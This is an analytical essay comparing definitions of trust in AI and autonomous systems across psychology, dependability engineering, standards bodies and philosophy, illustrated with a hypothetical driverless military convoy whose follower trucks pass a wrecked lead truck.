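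In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) adapt the idea of trust between people differently, leaving out motives. They argue that technology has no will, so people look for functionality instead of ability, reliability instead of integrity, and helpfulness, such as a good help menu, instead of benevolence. They still define trust in technology as a willingness to depend on it when things could go wrong. They use brain surgery to show that people can trust competence alone, since patients rely mainly on the doctor's skill because almost every doctor will try to operate well.

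Patients can worry most about a surgeon's skill because they already assume that the surgeon wants them to survive. The convoy's crew have no such general reason to assume that the trucks' settings favour them. A help menu might tell them what the settings are, but it would be just as helpful if the settings were against them.

### Is trust in motives less fragile?

Motives affect trust between people a good deal, even apart from skill. FORRT, an organisation that promotes training in open research, summarises an early experiment in which Deutsch gave the players of a game either a cooperative or a competitive motivation. Trust emerged in 89 percent of the cooperative group and 12.5 percent of the competitive group. Some of that gap may reflect cooperation rather than trust. Mayer and colleagues complain that researchers who study such games tend to equate the two.

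Lee and See write that trust based on understanding an agent's motives "will be less fragile" than trust based only on reliable performance. This is plausible. A soldier who trusts the trucks only because of their record will trust them less after each unexplained halt. But if she knows that the designers prioritized protecting her, she may interpret the same halt as caution.

Lee and See credit the claim to research on couples. In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) surveyed established couples and divided trust in a partner into predictability, dependability and faith. According to York University's scoring notes for their questionnaire, predictability concerns the consistency of a partner's behaviour, dependability the partner's character, and faith the caring one expects in an uncertain future. Love and happiness were closely tied to faith and to the belief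 that the partner's motives were intrinsic, meaning that the partner valued the relationship for its own sake.

A survey like this can show that faith and happiness go together, but not whose trust survives a disappointment, which is what "less fragile" means. Rempel himself now calls the study "seriously under-powered" by today's standards and its results preliminary.

Better evidence came later from *Trust and partner-enhancing attributions in close relationships* (Miller and Rempel, 2004), in which 75 married couples discussed a recurring conflict and then rated each other's behaviour and motives. About two years later, the researchers measured trust again in 54 of the couples. In Rempel's summary, trust was more likely to grow if people had credited their partner with good motives even when they thought the partner had behaved badly. This is close to what Lee and See claim. But trust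 and charitable interpretation reinforced each other over the two years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of crediting a partner with good motives. The 21 missing couples may also have included some whose trust had collapsed.

The 1985 theory's implication that trust grows as partners gain experience of each other has held up less well. Campbell and Camanto (2025), in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, report that hardly anyone had tested it systematically. In their own comparison, 387 people in relationships of under six months trusted their partners at least as much as 460 people in relationships of over five years. This comparison is weak evidence about how fragile trust is, because people who lost trust and left would not be in the five-year group. The theory's three components did reappear in the new data.

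Even if the claim is true of couples, it may not apply to trucks. Lee and See also cite research suggesting that trust with several bases is more stable than trust with one. A wife who understands her husband's motives usually knows his record too, so her trust may be more stable only because it has more than one basis. The closest evidence from technology in their review is a study of workers adapting to new computer systems. The workers' trust rested first on trial and error, then on understanding how the systems worked, and finally on faith. Lee and See treat this faith as trust based on purpose, but a worker can have faith in a machine without knowing anything about its designers' intentions.

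Trust in motives is also lost in a distinct way. Rempel writes that couples explain away small lapses, but that a single act of infidelity or violence can destroy the trust completely. Likewise, a crew who believed the trucks would protect them might forgive a dozen false stops but never again trust a truck that had driven past their wreck.

Durable trust may also be misplaced. The couples' questionnaire treats believing a partner's excuses, even when they "sound rather unlikely", as a sign of trust. That may be good for a marriage, but a soldier's trust would be poorly calibrated if he or she kept finding excuses for a faulty truck.

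### What the definitions include

The definitions can be compared by what they explicitly mention.

| Definition | Kind of state | Goal | Whose goal | Uncertainty | Vulnerability | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotter | Expectation | No | None given | No | No | No |
| Barber, on competence | Expectation | No | None given | No | No | No |
| Barber, on moral duty | Expectation | Interests | The trustor's | No | No | Yes |
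| Mayer and colleagues | Willingness | An important action | The trustor's | Implied | Yes | No |
| Lee and See | Attitude | Yes | The trustor's | Yes | Yes | No |
| CSET | Confidence | Yes | Unspecified | No | No | No |

Only Barber's expectation of special concern mentions a motive. Mayer and colleagues and Lee and See treat motives as reasons for trusting someone, not as part of what trust is, so it would be unfair to criticise CSET alone for leaving motives out of its definition. But the CSET definition does differ from theirs on whose goals count, since both of theirs refer to what matters to the trustor.

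Both definitions also include vulnerability, so Lee and See would not say that the retired engineer trusts the trucks while he reads test reports safely at home. Mayer and colleagues might, because they see trust as only the willingness to take a risk. They write that "one does not need to risk anything in order to trust". On their view, the engineer trusts the trucks if he would be willing to lead them.

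Suppose the Army offers him the driver's seat for a run through hostile country, and he declines. His opinion of the trucks hasn't changed since that morning, so under the CSET definition his trust hasn't either. He may have been confident in the trucks without ever trusting them. Or he may trust them but fear mines, which Mayer and colleagues would count as a risk of the situation rather than a lack of trust in the trucks.

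The Army could learn more by asking whether he would travel the same road with human drivers behind him. If he agrees, even though he thinks those drivers are no more reliable than the software, he wants something from whoever is behind him that his estimate of their reliability doesn't cover. Most likely he thinks the human drivers would stop to help him if he hit a mine. A defender of the CSET definition could reply that rescue is just one more task for the Army to define, but someone would first have to notice that the person in front wanted it.

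## Trust in engineering: reliability, dependability and trustworthiness

The retired engineer who read the test reports at home could have expressed his confidence in the trucks as a number. Engineers define reliability as the probability that an item will perform a required function for a stated time under stated conditions. Calling a truck 90 percent reliable is meaningless without specifying the function, the time and the conditions. A truck might, for example, have a 90 percent chance of holding its place in a convoy for 100 hours on dry roads.

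### Reliability as a probability

The simplest calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which means that a truck still running after a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If the rate is λ failures an hour, the truck's chance of getting through a very short interval Δt is about 1 − λΔt. Multiplying the chances for all the short intervals up to time t gives the probability that the truck has not yet failed:

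R(t) = exp(−λt)

At a failure rate λ of 0.001 an hour, the chance of running for 100 hours without a failure is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. The average time to failure is 1/λ, or 1,000 hours, but the chance that the truck lasts that long is only exp(−1), or about 0.37. If a convoy has four followers that fail independently, and one stopped truck holds up the rest, the chance that all four complete the 100 hours drops to 0.905 to the fourth power, or about 0.67.

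Very low failure rates are hard to confirm. *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, suggests using such numbers to justify trust in computer-controlled systems, and mentions a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ as a design target in avionics. If that means failures per hour, as it usually does, an aircraft flying day and night would average more than 100,000 years between failures. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers have to argue for the figure partly from the design.

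The formula suits parts that break at random, but software doesn't wear out. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 set of definitions by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, describes design faults that lie dormant until a particular input activates them. If standing water activates a fault in a truck's software, the truck may run on dry roads for a year without failing and then fail at the first ford, so an average failure rate would not describe its reliability in either place.

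### Dependability and accepted dependence

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It includes reliability (a truck keeps running), availability (it is ready when the convoy leaves), safety (it causes no catastrophe), integrity (nobody has improperly altered its software) and maintainability (mechanics can repair and modify it).

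These qualities can conflict. A truck that halts whenever its sensor readings conflict is safer for pedestrians but less available to the crew. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-halt" if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by stopping, and "fail-safe" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. On a road inside a base, a truck that stops when its software can't interpret a situation is probably both. In an ambush it is still fail-halt, but stopping is no longer a minor failure because it can get people killed.

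Their vocabulary also helps explain the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. The separated antenna cable was a fault, which caused an error in the GPS receiver's calculated position. When the receiver passed on the wrong position, its service failed, and this failure was a fault for the autopilot. Avižienis and colleagues also warn that faults with a common cause tend to produce similar errors. The ship's alarm compared two positions, so it could not detect similar errors in both.

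Since every system fails sometimes, they offer a second definition as a practical test. A system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and that limit can change. An early specification for the Advanced Automation System, a planned American air traffic control system, allowed 3 seconds of complete outage a year, or 99.99999 percent availability. A new contract in 1994 allowed 5 minutes a year, or about 99.999 percent. A computer that was down for one minute a year would have counted as dependable only under the second limit.

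Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". System A depends on system B to the extent that B's failures would affect A, and A trusts B to the extent that somebody has accepted this dependence. The acceptance may be explicit, as in a contract, or it may be unthinking or even unwilling. In their measure of trust, the fewer means A has of tolerating B's failures, the more it trusts B.

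In the convoy plan that RAND preferred as a first step, a soldier rides in each follower truck so that the convoy can tolerate the truck's failures. If the Army removes that soldier, its trust in the trucks increases by this measure, even if every officer involved privately expects them to fail disastrously. Lee and See would call this reliance. It would not be trust under the CSET definition, because nobody is confident in the trucks.

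Security engineers similarly call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the system's security, whether or not it deserves that trust. The radio link that carries commands from the lead truck is trusted in this sense if anyone who takes it over can steer the following trucks off the road. The label marks a risk, so designers usually try to have as few trusted components as possible.

### Official definitions of trustworthiness

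Standards bodies generally define trustworthiness rather than trust. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology, an advisory group based this wording on what several people's contributions had in common. The definition covers AI but isn't specific to it. It also appears in the two bodies' earlier overview of trustworthiness in AI, as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, a guide to that overview.

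The vocabulary is still in its first edition, which ISO (2022) lists as published, with its latest review closed. The general standard for AI terms is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), corrected in December 2025. Its chapter on trustworthiness covers reliability alongside robustness, controllability, transparency and fairness.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no equally short definition. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing the risks of AI, explains that trustworthy systems often need to respond to many criteria "that are of value to interested parties". It lists seven characteristics of such systems:

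- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The framework is voluntary. Version 1.0 is still current, although NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces that a revision is in progress. According to an update in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those changes may affect the entry on fairness, but they do not obviously bear on whose goals a trustworthy system should serve.

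| Term | Standard for judging the system | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A required function under stated conditions | Whoever writes the specification |
| Dependability, in Avižienis and colleagues | The intended function, with an acceptable level of failure | Whoever agrees the specification |
| Trustworthiness, in ISO/IEC | Stakeholders' expectations | The stakeholders, who may include the user |
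| Trustworthiness, in NIST | Criteria of value to interested parties | The interested parties, who may include the user |

None of these definitions refers to the user's goals as such. The ISO/IEC definition comes closest, but the expectations it mentions can be either predictions or demands. The crew of the wrecked truck predicted from the system's answer that the following trucks would drive past them. The trucks met that expectation, and anyone could verify that they did. If the crew also expected rescue because they thought the Army owed it to them, the trucks did not meet that expectation.

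ISO/IEC (2022), in the introduction to its vocabulary, leaves stakeholders to judge whether a product meets their expectations. The stakeholders in the convoy case would disagree, because they include the soldiers at the besieged outpost, who expected to receive their ammunition.

### Trust as an estimated probability

Some computer scientists define trust for programs that must decide whom to rely on, an approach known as computational trust. For example, a program that buys goods in an online market may have only records of earlier sales to use in choosing between sellers. Its designers can have it estimate the probability that each seller will behave well, and they call this estimate trust.

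A common method starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then updates by Bayes' rule after each sale. After s successes and f failures, the result is a beta distribution whose mean is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

For 18 successes and 2 failures, the estimate is 19/22, or about 0.86. This is below the observed success rate of 0.90 because the formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matter less as real evidence accumulates. A seller with no record gets 1/2, and one good sale raises that to 2/3. With 180 successes and 20 failures, the estimate is about 0.90. It is also more certain, because the standard deviation of the distribution falls from about 0.07 to about 0.02.

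The same calculation applies to a truck. Suppose a follower truck has met 20 obstacles, all on dry roads, and handled 18 correctly. A soldier could reasonably put its chance of handling the next such obstacle at 0.86. But if half the obstacles on her next route are flooded fords, which the truck has never met, its chance of handling an obstacle on that route is half of 0.86 plus half of an unknown number, so it could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.93. Another thousand trials on dry roads would make the 0.86 more precise but would not narrow this range, because they provide no information about fords.

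Avižienis and colleagues therefore want test inputs to match the "operational profile", the mix of inputs the system will receive in use. This is especially difficult in war because the enemy chooses some of the inputs. An enemy who learns that the trucks handle fallen trees well but struggle to ford streams will try to force them into the water.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a success. If the follower steered around a wrecked lead truck in one of the 20 cases, the Army might record that case as a success and the crew as a failure. Each would then correctly calculate a different level of trust.

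Engineers have also modelled people's trust in machines. *TRIFoRM Final Report* (Hooper, Pickering and colleagues, 2015) describes a European project, OPTET, which predicted how users' trust would change with their experiences of a system that was usually but not always trustworthy. Hooper and colleagues thought this was enough for the project's engineering purposes but missed how people really felt about such systems. They interviewed people who might use or provide technology for monitoring chronic pain.

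One concern was that consultants might not look at the data, in which case patients would neither trust nor use the system. More accurate sensors would not solve this, because the patients wanted somebody to treat their pain, not just record it. As engineers often do, the researchers added the patients' loss of interest to the OPTET model as a threat, and user training as a way to control it. This small pilot project in one field can't establish how common the concern is, but it suggests that a record of good performance may omit something users care about.

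### Building trust into the system

Much defence research aims to produce trust through design. Konaev and colleagues describe an approach in which developers ask users which features would give them confidence, write those features into the requirements, implement them, and certify them through testing. They quote a source calling for trust to be "deeply embedded in the fabric of the system".

Transparency is one such feature, as in the truck that can explain in advance what it would do at an obstacle. Robustness is another. Researchers once fooled an image classifier into labelling a picture of a turtle as a gun by making changes too small for people to see. DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception looks for defences against such attacks. Testing is meant to show users that these features work. Under DARPA's plans for another programme, Air Combat Evolution, fighter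 instructors would watch algorithms practise dogfighting, and the fights would become harder and more realistic once pilots thought they could trust the algorithms in the easy ones.

The ISO (2020) overview of trustworthiness covers similar methods, including transparency, explainability and controllability. It does not specify levels of trustworthiness, so a developer can use it to improve a truck but not to judge when the truck is good enough.

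Two experiments that Konaev and colleagues describe suggest that a robot's performance affects trust more than its transparency does. In one, participants trusted a robotic mule less after it made errors, and displaying information about its reasoning did not soften the effect. In the other, people worked with a robot on reconnaissance missions, and its explanations made no significant difference to their trust when it was able and reliable. But as far as the descriptions show, neither experiment gave participants reason to doubt what the robot was trying to do. An explanation might matter more to someone who had such doubts.

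*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), describes trust as a relative measure of how operators experience and perceive a system's behaviour, when their own performance depends partly on that system. Trust is therefore not an innate trait of the system, in the passage quoted by Konaev and colleagues. This counts against the whole engineering approach, because engineers cannot set operators' trust when they build the system.

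An Army Research Lab study gives him some support. The researchers divided soldiers into four groups by demographics, personality, responses to uncertainty and first impressions of automation, then analysed their facial expressions during automated driving. The groups reacted differently, and the researchers concluded that a change such as a new display might not be necessary for everyone. But facial expressions are an indirect sign of trust, and the groups may have differed in anxiety or in how much they showed it.

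A companion paper, CNA (2017), adds that the people who design autonomous systems are not aligned with those who plan how to use them. A unit that intends to drive off-road may therefore receive a truck designed for highways. The features that justify trusting the truck on highways do not justify the same trust off-road.

Engineers can reply that they were never really building trust. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) complains that talking about trust makes unrelated problems look alike. He wants people to specify whose trust they need and whether it is subjective or objective. An officer's speech might change a soldier's willingness to lead the convoy, which is subjective, but it can't change whether the evidence justifies relying on the brakes, which is objective.

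The Naval Postgraduate School's *T&E of AI and Autonomy* takes a similar approach to test and evaluation. It promotes the assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is fit for a particular use. The authorities who regulate a system should have enough "justified confidence" in its trustworthiness to permit its use. The school also concedes part of Ilachinski's point by warning that engineers can build a system that works as intended but that people can't interact with in the necessary ways.

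This is a good reply, but the authorities who examine the evidence are seldom the people in the lead truck. A soldier who has not seen the assurance case needs to trust the authorities as well as the machine, and they may have approved the machine for a purpose other than hers.

### Reliability from the user's side

Most of the CSET definition translates easily into engineering terms. The system's "ability to accomplish defined tasks" is close to the probability that it will perform its required function. The "reliability of the system's conclusions" is the proportion of its outputs that are correct, which engineers would usually measure per decision rather than per hour. "Confidence" is the user's estimate of both. If the truck has a 90 percent chance of lasting the journey and a soldier puts the chance at 90 percent, the soldier has estimated its reliability correctly and has well-calibrated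 trust under the CSET definition.

The engineering version is stricter in that it requires a stated time and conditions. The CSET definition mentions neither, so a soldier could satisfy it with a general feeling that the trucks are good. But the CSET definition includes goals as well as tasks.

Like the CSET definition, the engineering one leaves out the soldier's vulnerability, since R(t) is the same whoever is sitting in the lead truck. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) argues that engineers tend to replace vulnerability with risk or uncertainty, perhaps because these are easier to express as probabilities. The paper also points out that people can suffer when a machine does its task exactly as expected but produces a result they didn't want.

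Engineers know that specifications can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failed if it violates the specification or if the specification does not adequately describe the system's function, which is what the system is intended to do. A specification may, for example, describe the environment incompletely. Checking for such mistakes is called validation. If the Army intended the trucks to get soldiers out of an ambush, a truck that follows its specification by halting at a fallen tree has failed by engineering standards too.

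Validation is less useful when the specification describes the intended function perfectly but the user wants something else. The Army intended the trucks to deliver ammunition, and the followers that steered round the wreck did so. An engineer who wanted to protect the crew would probably turn to safety, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. If the Army decided that abandoning an injured crew is such a consequence, the engineers could design the trucks to avoid it and test whether they do.

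But Avižienis and colleagues allow a specification to omit some attributes, and they accept that engineers may have to trade safety against availability. If the Army puts delivery first, its engineers can build trucks that are reliable, thoroughly validated and within every limit on failure it has set. A soldier who studied the evidence would then have excellent reasons to expect the trucks to drive past her if she hit a mine.

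## Trust in philosophy: how it differs from reliance

Many philosophers would say this soldier relies on the trucks without trusting them. She depends on them and can predict what they will do, as a sailor does with the tide. Philosophers who separate trust from reliance disagree about what else trust requires. Some say it requires the trustee's good will, while others say it requires the trustor's readiness to feel betrayed, the trustee's stake in the relationship, or a commitment the trustee has made. The CSET definition includes none of these conditions.

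### Kant's neighbours

Immanuel Kant walked through Königsberg so punctually that his neighbours set their clocks by him. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, remarks that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. They had good evidence that he was reliable and were confident in him in much the way Konaev and colleagues describe, but he was not walking for their benefit, so he owed them no explanation if he started late.

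Baier concludes that trusting people means relying on their good will towards oneself. One can also rely on their habits, fears or greed. She illustrates this with a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to shop may keep buying there. They can rely on fear of the new security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to protect his profits. They trust him only if they also rely on him to want them unharmed. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will.

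Her definition includes the vulnerability that the CSET definition omits. It also excludes the ambushers who count on the trucks to stop at a felled tree. Baier names blackmailers and terrorists among those who plan around other people's reactions, and so rely on those people without trusting them.

She also describes trust as A entrusting B with some valued thing C, usually with some discretion in how B looks after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. By the same reasoning, a follower truck that left the convoy to find a safer road might exceed what the soldier had entrusted to it, even if it protected its cargo very well.

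Later philosophers have often turned Baier's remark about Kant into a test, on which people are betrayed when trust fails but merely disappointed when reliance fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust, though it cites one philosopher who resists this. But Baier wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and the paper *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that many breaches of trust only let people down. A defender who fails to guard the near post, for example, lets his goalkeeper down without betraying him. The paper reserves betrayal for breaches of loyalty, so a getaway driver who fails to bring a fast car lets the gang down, but she betrays them if she goes to the police.

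This correction makes it easier to argue that people can trust machines. It sounds less absurd to say that a stalled truck let its crew down, as the defender lets down the goalkeeper, than to say that it betrayed them. But even letting them down seems to require that the truck had a role and failed to perform it.

### Good will and the confidence trickster

In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Karen Jones kept good will in her account but defined trust as an attitude of optimism about the trustee's good will and competence. The trustor also expects the trustee to respond favourably to the thought that someone is counting on her. Kant's neighbours didn't expect that of him, and he would have gone for his walk whether or not they were setting their clocks by it.

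Optimism also affects how people interpret evidence. Jones writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that trust leads to "selective interpretation", so that a trusting person can be fooled. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* did something similar when he took a radar target for his buoy, and he presumably didn't attribute good will to the GPS receiver. Confidence alone can evidently make people interpret evidence selectively, so selective interpretation can't distinguish trust from reliance.

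Follower trucks fail both Baier's and Jones's tests if, as most people assume, they have no will. Engineers could program a truck to slow down whenever the crew ahead signalled that they needed it to. That would resemble the response Jones describes, but any good will behind it would belong to the engineers.

Richard Holton, another philosopher, objected in 1994 that relying on someone's good will isn't enough for trust, even among people. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's kindness and is vulnerable to its limits, but he doesn't trust her. Holton thought the trickster lacks what P. F. Strawson called the participant stance, which means treating someone as a person one can resent or thank rather than as an object to manage. Someone who trusts from this stance is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails and grateful if she doesn't.

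Holton describes a climber who can take either a rope or his partner's hand and thinks them equally reliable. If he takes the hand, he trusts his partner, which strengthens their relationship a little. If he takes the rope, he only relies on it. The CSET definition can't distinguish trust from reliance here, because he is equally confident in the hand and the rope.

In Holton's account, trust depends on the trustor's stance, so people may be able to trust a machine by treating it as a person. A soldier might feel wronged when a follower truck stalls and grateful when it brakes in time. But Holton contrasted the anger people feel when a car breaks down with the betrayal they feel when a friend lets them down. The soldier's resentment would be real, but it would make sense only if the truck could owe her something.

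### Coinciding and encapsulated interests

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, the political theorist Russell Hardin writes that I trust you because I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously. You want our relationship to continue, which gives you your own reason to consider what I need. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest", because the trustee's interests contain the trustor's. He thought that trust needed neither kindness nor special feelings.

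Two parties can want the same thing without meeting this condition. Suppose a civilian water tanker uses the same road as a military convoy every week. Its driver and the soldiers all want the road free of mines, and the soldiers clear it. But their interests merely coincide with his. They would clear it just the same if he did not exist, and he would lose his protection if they changed their route.

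Now suppose the soldiers buy their water from this driver and want to keep doing so. They then have a reason to wait when he has a puncture, and to warn him before they change route. On an ordinary day the two arrangements look the same from the roadside, because in both the convoy clears the mines and the tanker arrives safely. The driver's confidence may also be equally high and equally well founded in both, as long as nothing changes.

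The difference appears when helping the driver requires a sacrifice from the soldiers. They have no reason to make it if their interests only coincide with his, but if they encapsulate his interests, they have a reason to sacrifice up to roughly what the relationship is worth to them. This limit is a weakness of Hardin's account. In the soldiers' last week in the country, the relationship is worth very little, so the driver should expect less of them, whereas someone who relied on their good will might still expect them to wait.

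*Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume that Hardin edited, reports Lawrence Becker's objection that trust of this calculating kind amounts to knowledge and power, and replies that Becker oversimplifies considerably. The tanker driver's case supports that reply. He has some power over the soldiers, since he could stop selling them water, and he knows something about their interests. But he can't force them to wait for him or be certain that they will.

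*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* gives a similar example, in which two people separately look for a good birthday present for the same friend. They have the same goal, but neither relies on the other, and their searches don't involve trust. So neither Hardin's account nor this one treats having the same goal as sufficient for trust.

A follower truck can't encapsulate a soldier's interests in Hardin's sense, because it doesn't value its relationship with her. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes autonomous systems as having "nothing to lose, and nothing to gain", and adds that an imbalance of vulnerability between partners is usually enough to undermine trust. Unlike the truck, a human driver who abandoned a stranded crew would have to face their friends that evening.

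Designers can still write the crew's interests into the truck's priorities. The truck would then act as if it encapsulated those interests, and it might do so more dependably than a person, whose incentives may change in the last week before leaving the country. But whoever controls the truck's software could remove those priorities overnight. The manufacturer has a stake of the kind Hardin had in mind, because it wants another contract, but its customer is the Army, so it has reason to consider the soldier's interests only as far as the Army makes them count.

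The crew that the trucks left behind had seen only coinciding interests. While the lead truck kept moving, delivering the ammunition and getting the crew to safety required the same driving. After the mine, delivering the ammunition no longer meant getting the crew to safety, and nothing in the trucks' settings made them stop.

Hardin also denied that confidence is enough for trust. He had great confidence that the sun would rise each day but did not trust it to do so in any meaningful sense, according to a 2008 book by Marek Kohn quoted in InterPARES Trust.

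### Commitment and collaboration

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Katherine Hawley thought that trust differs from reliance because of the trustee's commitment rather than any motive. In her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Her example is someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities. A colleague may come to depend on the leftovers and go hungry if he eats everything one day, but he has broken no trust because he never committed to feeding anyone.

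Hawley tested rival accounts by asking what they imply about distrust. In one example, an opponent campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes he mistakenly believes she committed. He bears her ill will and has no interest in helping her, but he is honest and fights fairly, so she need not distrust him. This is a problem for anyone who thinks distrust is just the expectation of ill will or opposed interests. A shelf that might collapse is unreliable, but nobody distrusts it in Hawley's sense, because it has no commitment to hold up the books.

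Applied to the convoy, Hawley's account shifts attention from the trucks to the people responsible for them. A human driver who told the crew before the run what he would do at a wreck would have made a commitment they could hold him to. The truck's answer to the same question was more like a forecast. If the Army committed itself to supplying the outpost, the soldiers there can trust the Army to send ammunition while relying on the trucks to bring it. If no one made a commitment to rescue the crew, their trust wasn't broken when the convoy drove on. The crew might reply that the Army makes such a commitment whenever it sends soldiers out, and Hawley's account allows that argument.

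*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* explains trust in terms of collaboration instead of commitment. One person trusts another to do something if it is part of a joint enterprise and she does her own part relying on him to do his. Kant and his neighbours had no joint enterprise, but surrendering soldiers share one with the enemies who hold their fire, because a surrender needs someone to accept it.

On this account, people can trust without having confidence, which fits badly with any definition of trust based on confidence. Soldiers may surrender although they are fairly sure the enemy will shoot them, and a climber with nothing else to hold may grab the hand of a partner whose grip he doubts. The paper counts both as trusting behaviour, even though the attitude behind it is distrust. If trucks can take part in a joint enterprise, then a soldier who leads the convoy under orders is trusting the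 trucks that follow her on that run, even though she thinks they are dangerous and has no confidence in them.

Whether the trucks take part in the enterprise depends on which sense of "supposed to" is meant. A truck is supposed to stop at obstacles in the way that a kettle is supposed to boil. A defender is supposed to cover the near post in a stronger sense, because he has agreed to do it and his team can fairly blame him if he doesn't. If collaboration requires the stronger sense, the soldier collaborates with the people who sent the trucks but only uses the trucks.

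### Can people trust machines?

In 2000 Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Daniel Howe wrote that "People trust people, not technology", a claim that McKnight and colleagues quote in order to reject it. The argument uses Baier's definition of trust as accepted vulnerability to another's ill will or lack of good will. If technology has no will, then nobody can trust it in this sense. The reasoning is valid, so an opponent has to reject either the definition or the claim that technology has no will.

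McKnight and colleagues reject the definition as too narrow. They note that pilots say they trust their radar to keep them clear of other aircraft in bad visibility, and that pilots who depend on radar are vulnerable to its failure whether or not it has a will. Ordinary speech is rather weak support for this, because people also say they trust the ice on a pond, and Baier could reply that they use one word for two things. But McKnight and colleagues accept much of her contrast. They write that a pilot deciding whether to hand over to a co-pilot or to the autopilot considers whether the co-pilot is willing, but considers only whether the autopilot is capable. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the judgement about the autopilot should be called trust.

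Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that talk of trusting AI does harm. He was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had called for trustworthy AI. He divided accounts of trust into three families. Affective accounts require the trustee to have emotions, and normative accounts require it to be responsible for what it does. AI meets neither requirement. It can satisfy rational accounts, which treat trust as a prediction about behaviour, but Ryan thought these describe reliance rather than trust. He worried that such talk diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use AI.

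The last step of Ryan's argument won't persuade anyone who already thinks that trust is a kind of prediction, but his worry about responsibility doesn't depend on that step. Investigators of the wrecked convoy might conclude that the crew had trusted the trucks too much, and never ask who decided that the trucks should drive on.

C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects without thinking the objects have a will. In his view, trust is an unquestioning attitude, which means relying on something while no longer asking whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope when she stops thinking about whether it will hold. On Holton's account, she could only rely on it. Nguyen also explains why people can feel betrayed when a phone fails. They have made it almost a part of their own thinking, like their memory, so they experience its failure as the failure of a part of themselves.

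This attitude and confidence can each exist without the other. A soldier may be entirely confident in the followers and still check on them every ten minutes because regulations require it. Another may get bored and stop checking without ever having formed a view of how reliable they are. Nguyen thinks people have to trust in this way because they can't examine everything they depend on, but he warns that it makes them very vulnerable. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* seem to have trusted their GPS in this sense.

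In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed a definition of trust in AI that is closer to engineering. A user trusts a system if she is vulnerable to its actions and expects it to uphold some contract, stated or implied. For a follower truck, the contract might be to hold its spacing on gravel in daylight. Her trust is warranted if it results from the system's ability to keep to the contract, and unwarranted if it results from something else, such as a reassuring voice. People write the contract and judge the machine against it, so the machine, unlike Hawley's trustee, doesn't have to commit itself to anything.

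This is very similar to the CSET definition, but it restores vulnerability. It also usefully requires people to specify what they trust a system to do, and "stop for an injured crew" could be one of the terms. But the soldier and the Army may each have a different contract in mind, and if the contract is only implied, neither may notice until the truck drives past an injured crew.

### Performance trust and moral trust

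In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) gives no single answer to whether people can trust machines. He adopts a distinction from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how people use words related to trust and found that the words fall into two groups. Performance trust concerns whether someone or something is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. People mostly apply performance trust to machines and both kinds to each other. The CSET definition describes performance trust almost exactly, so on this view it leaves out moral trust.

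Wood argues that people sometimes have good reason to consider moral trust in machines too. He imagines a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of civilians nearby. Another system strikes less reliably because its designers built in safeguards against killing civilians. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which is more trustworthy, since the question puts reliability and the protection of civilians on one scale. Trust may instead depend on the mission rather than the drone. A peacekeeping force might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while a regular unit fighting another army trusts it for the same lethality.

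The example of the two targeting systems is a good argument against measuring trust by performance alone, but it is less convincing as evidence that people can trust a machine morally. Malle and Ullman's results show how people use words, and people could call a machine "sincere" even if no machine is. Wood himself suggests that safeguards may show that the people who deploy the system have sincere respect for the laws of war. In that case, some of the moral trust is trust in those people.

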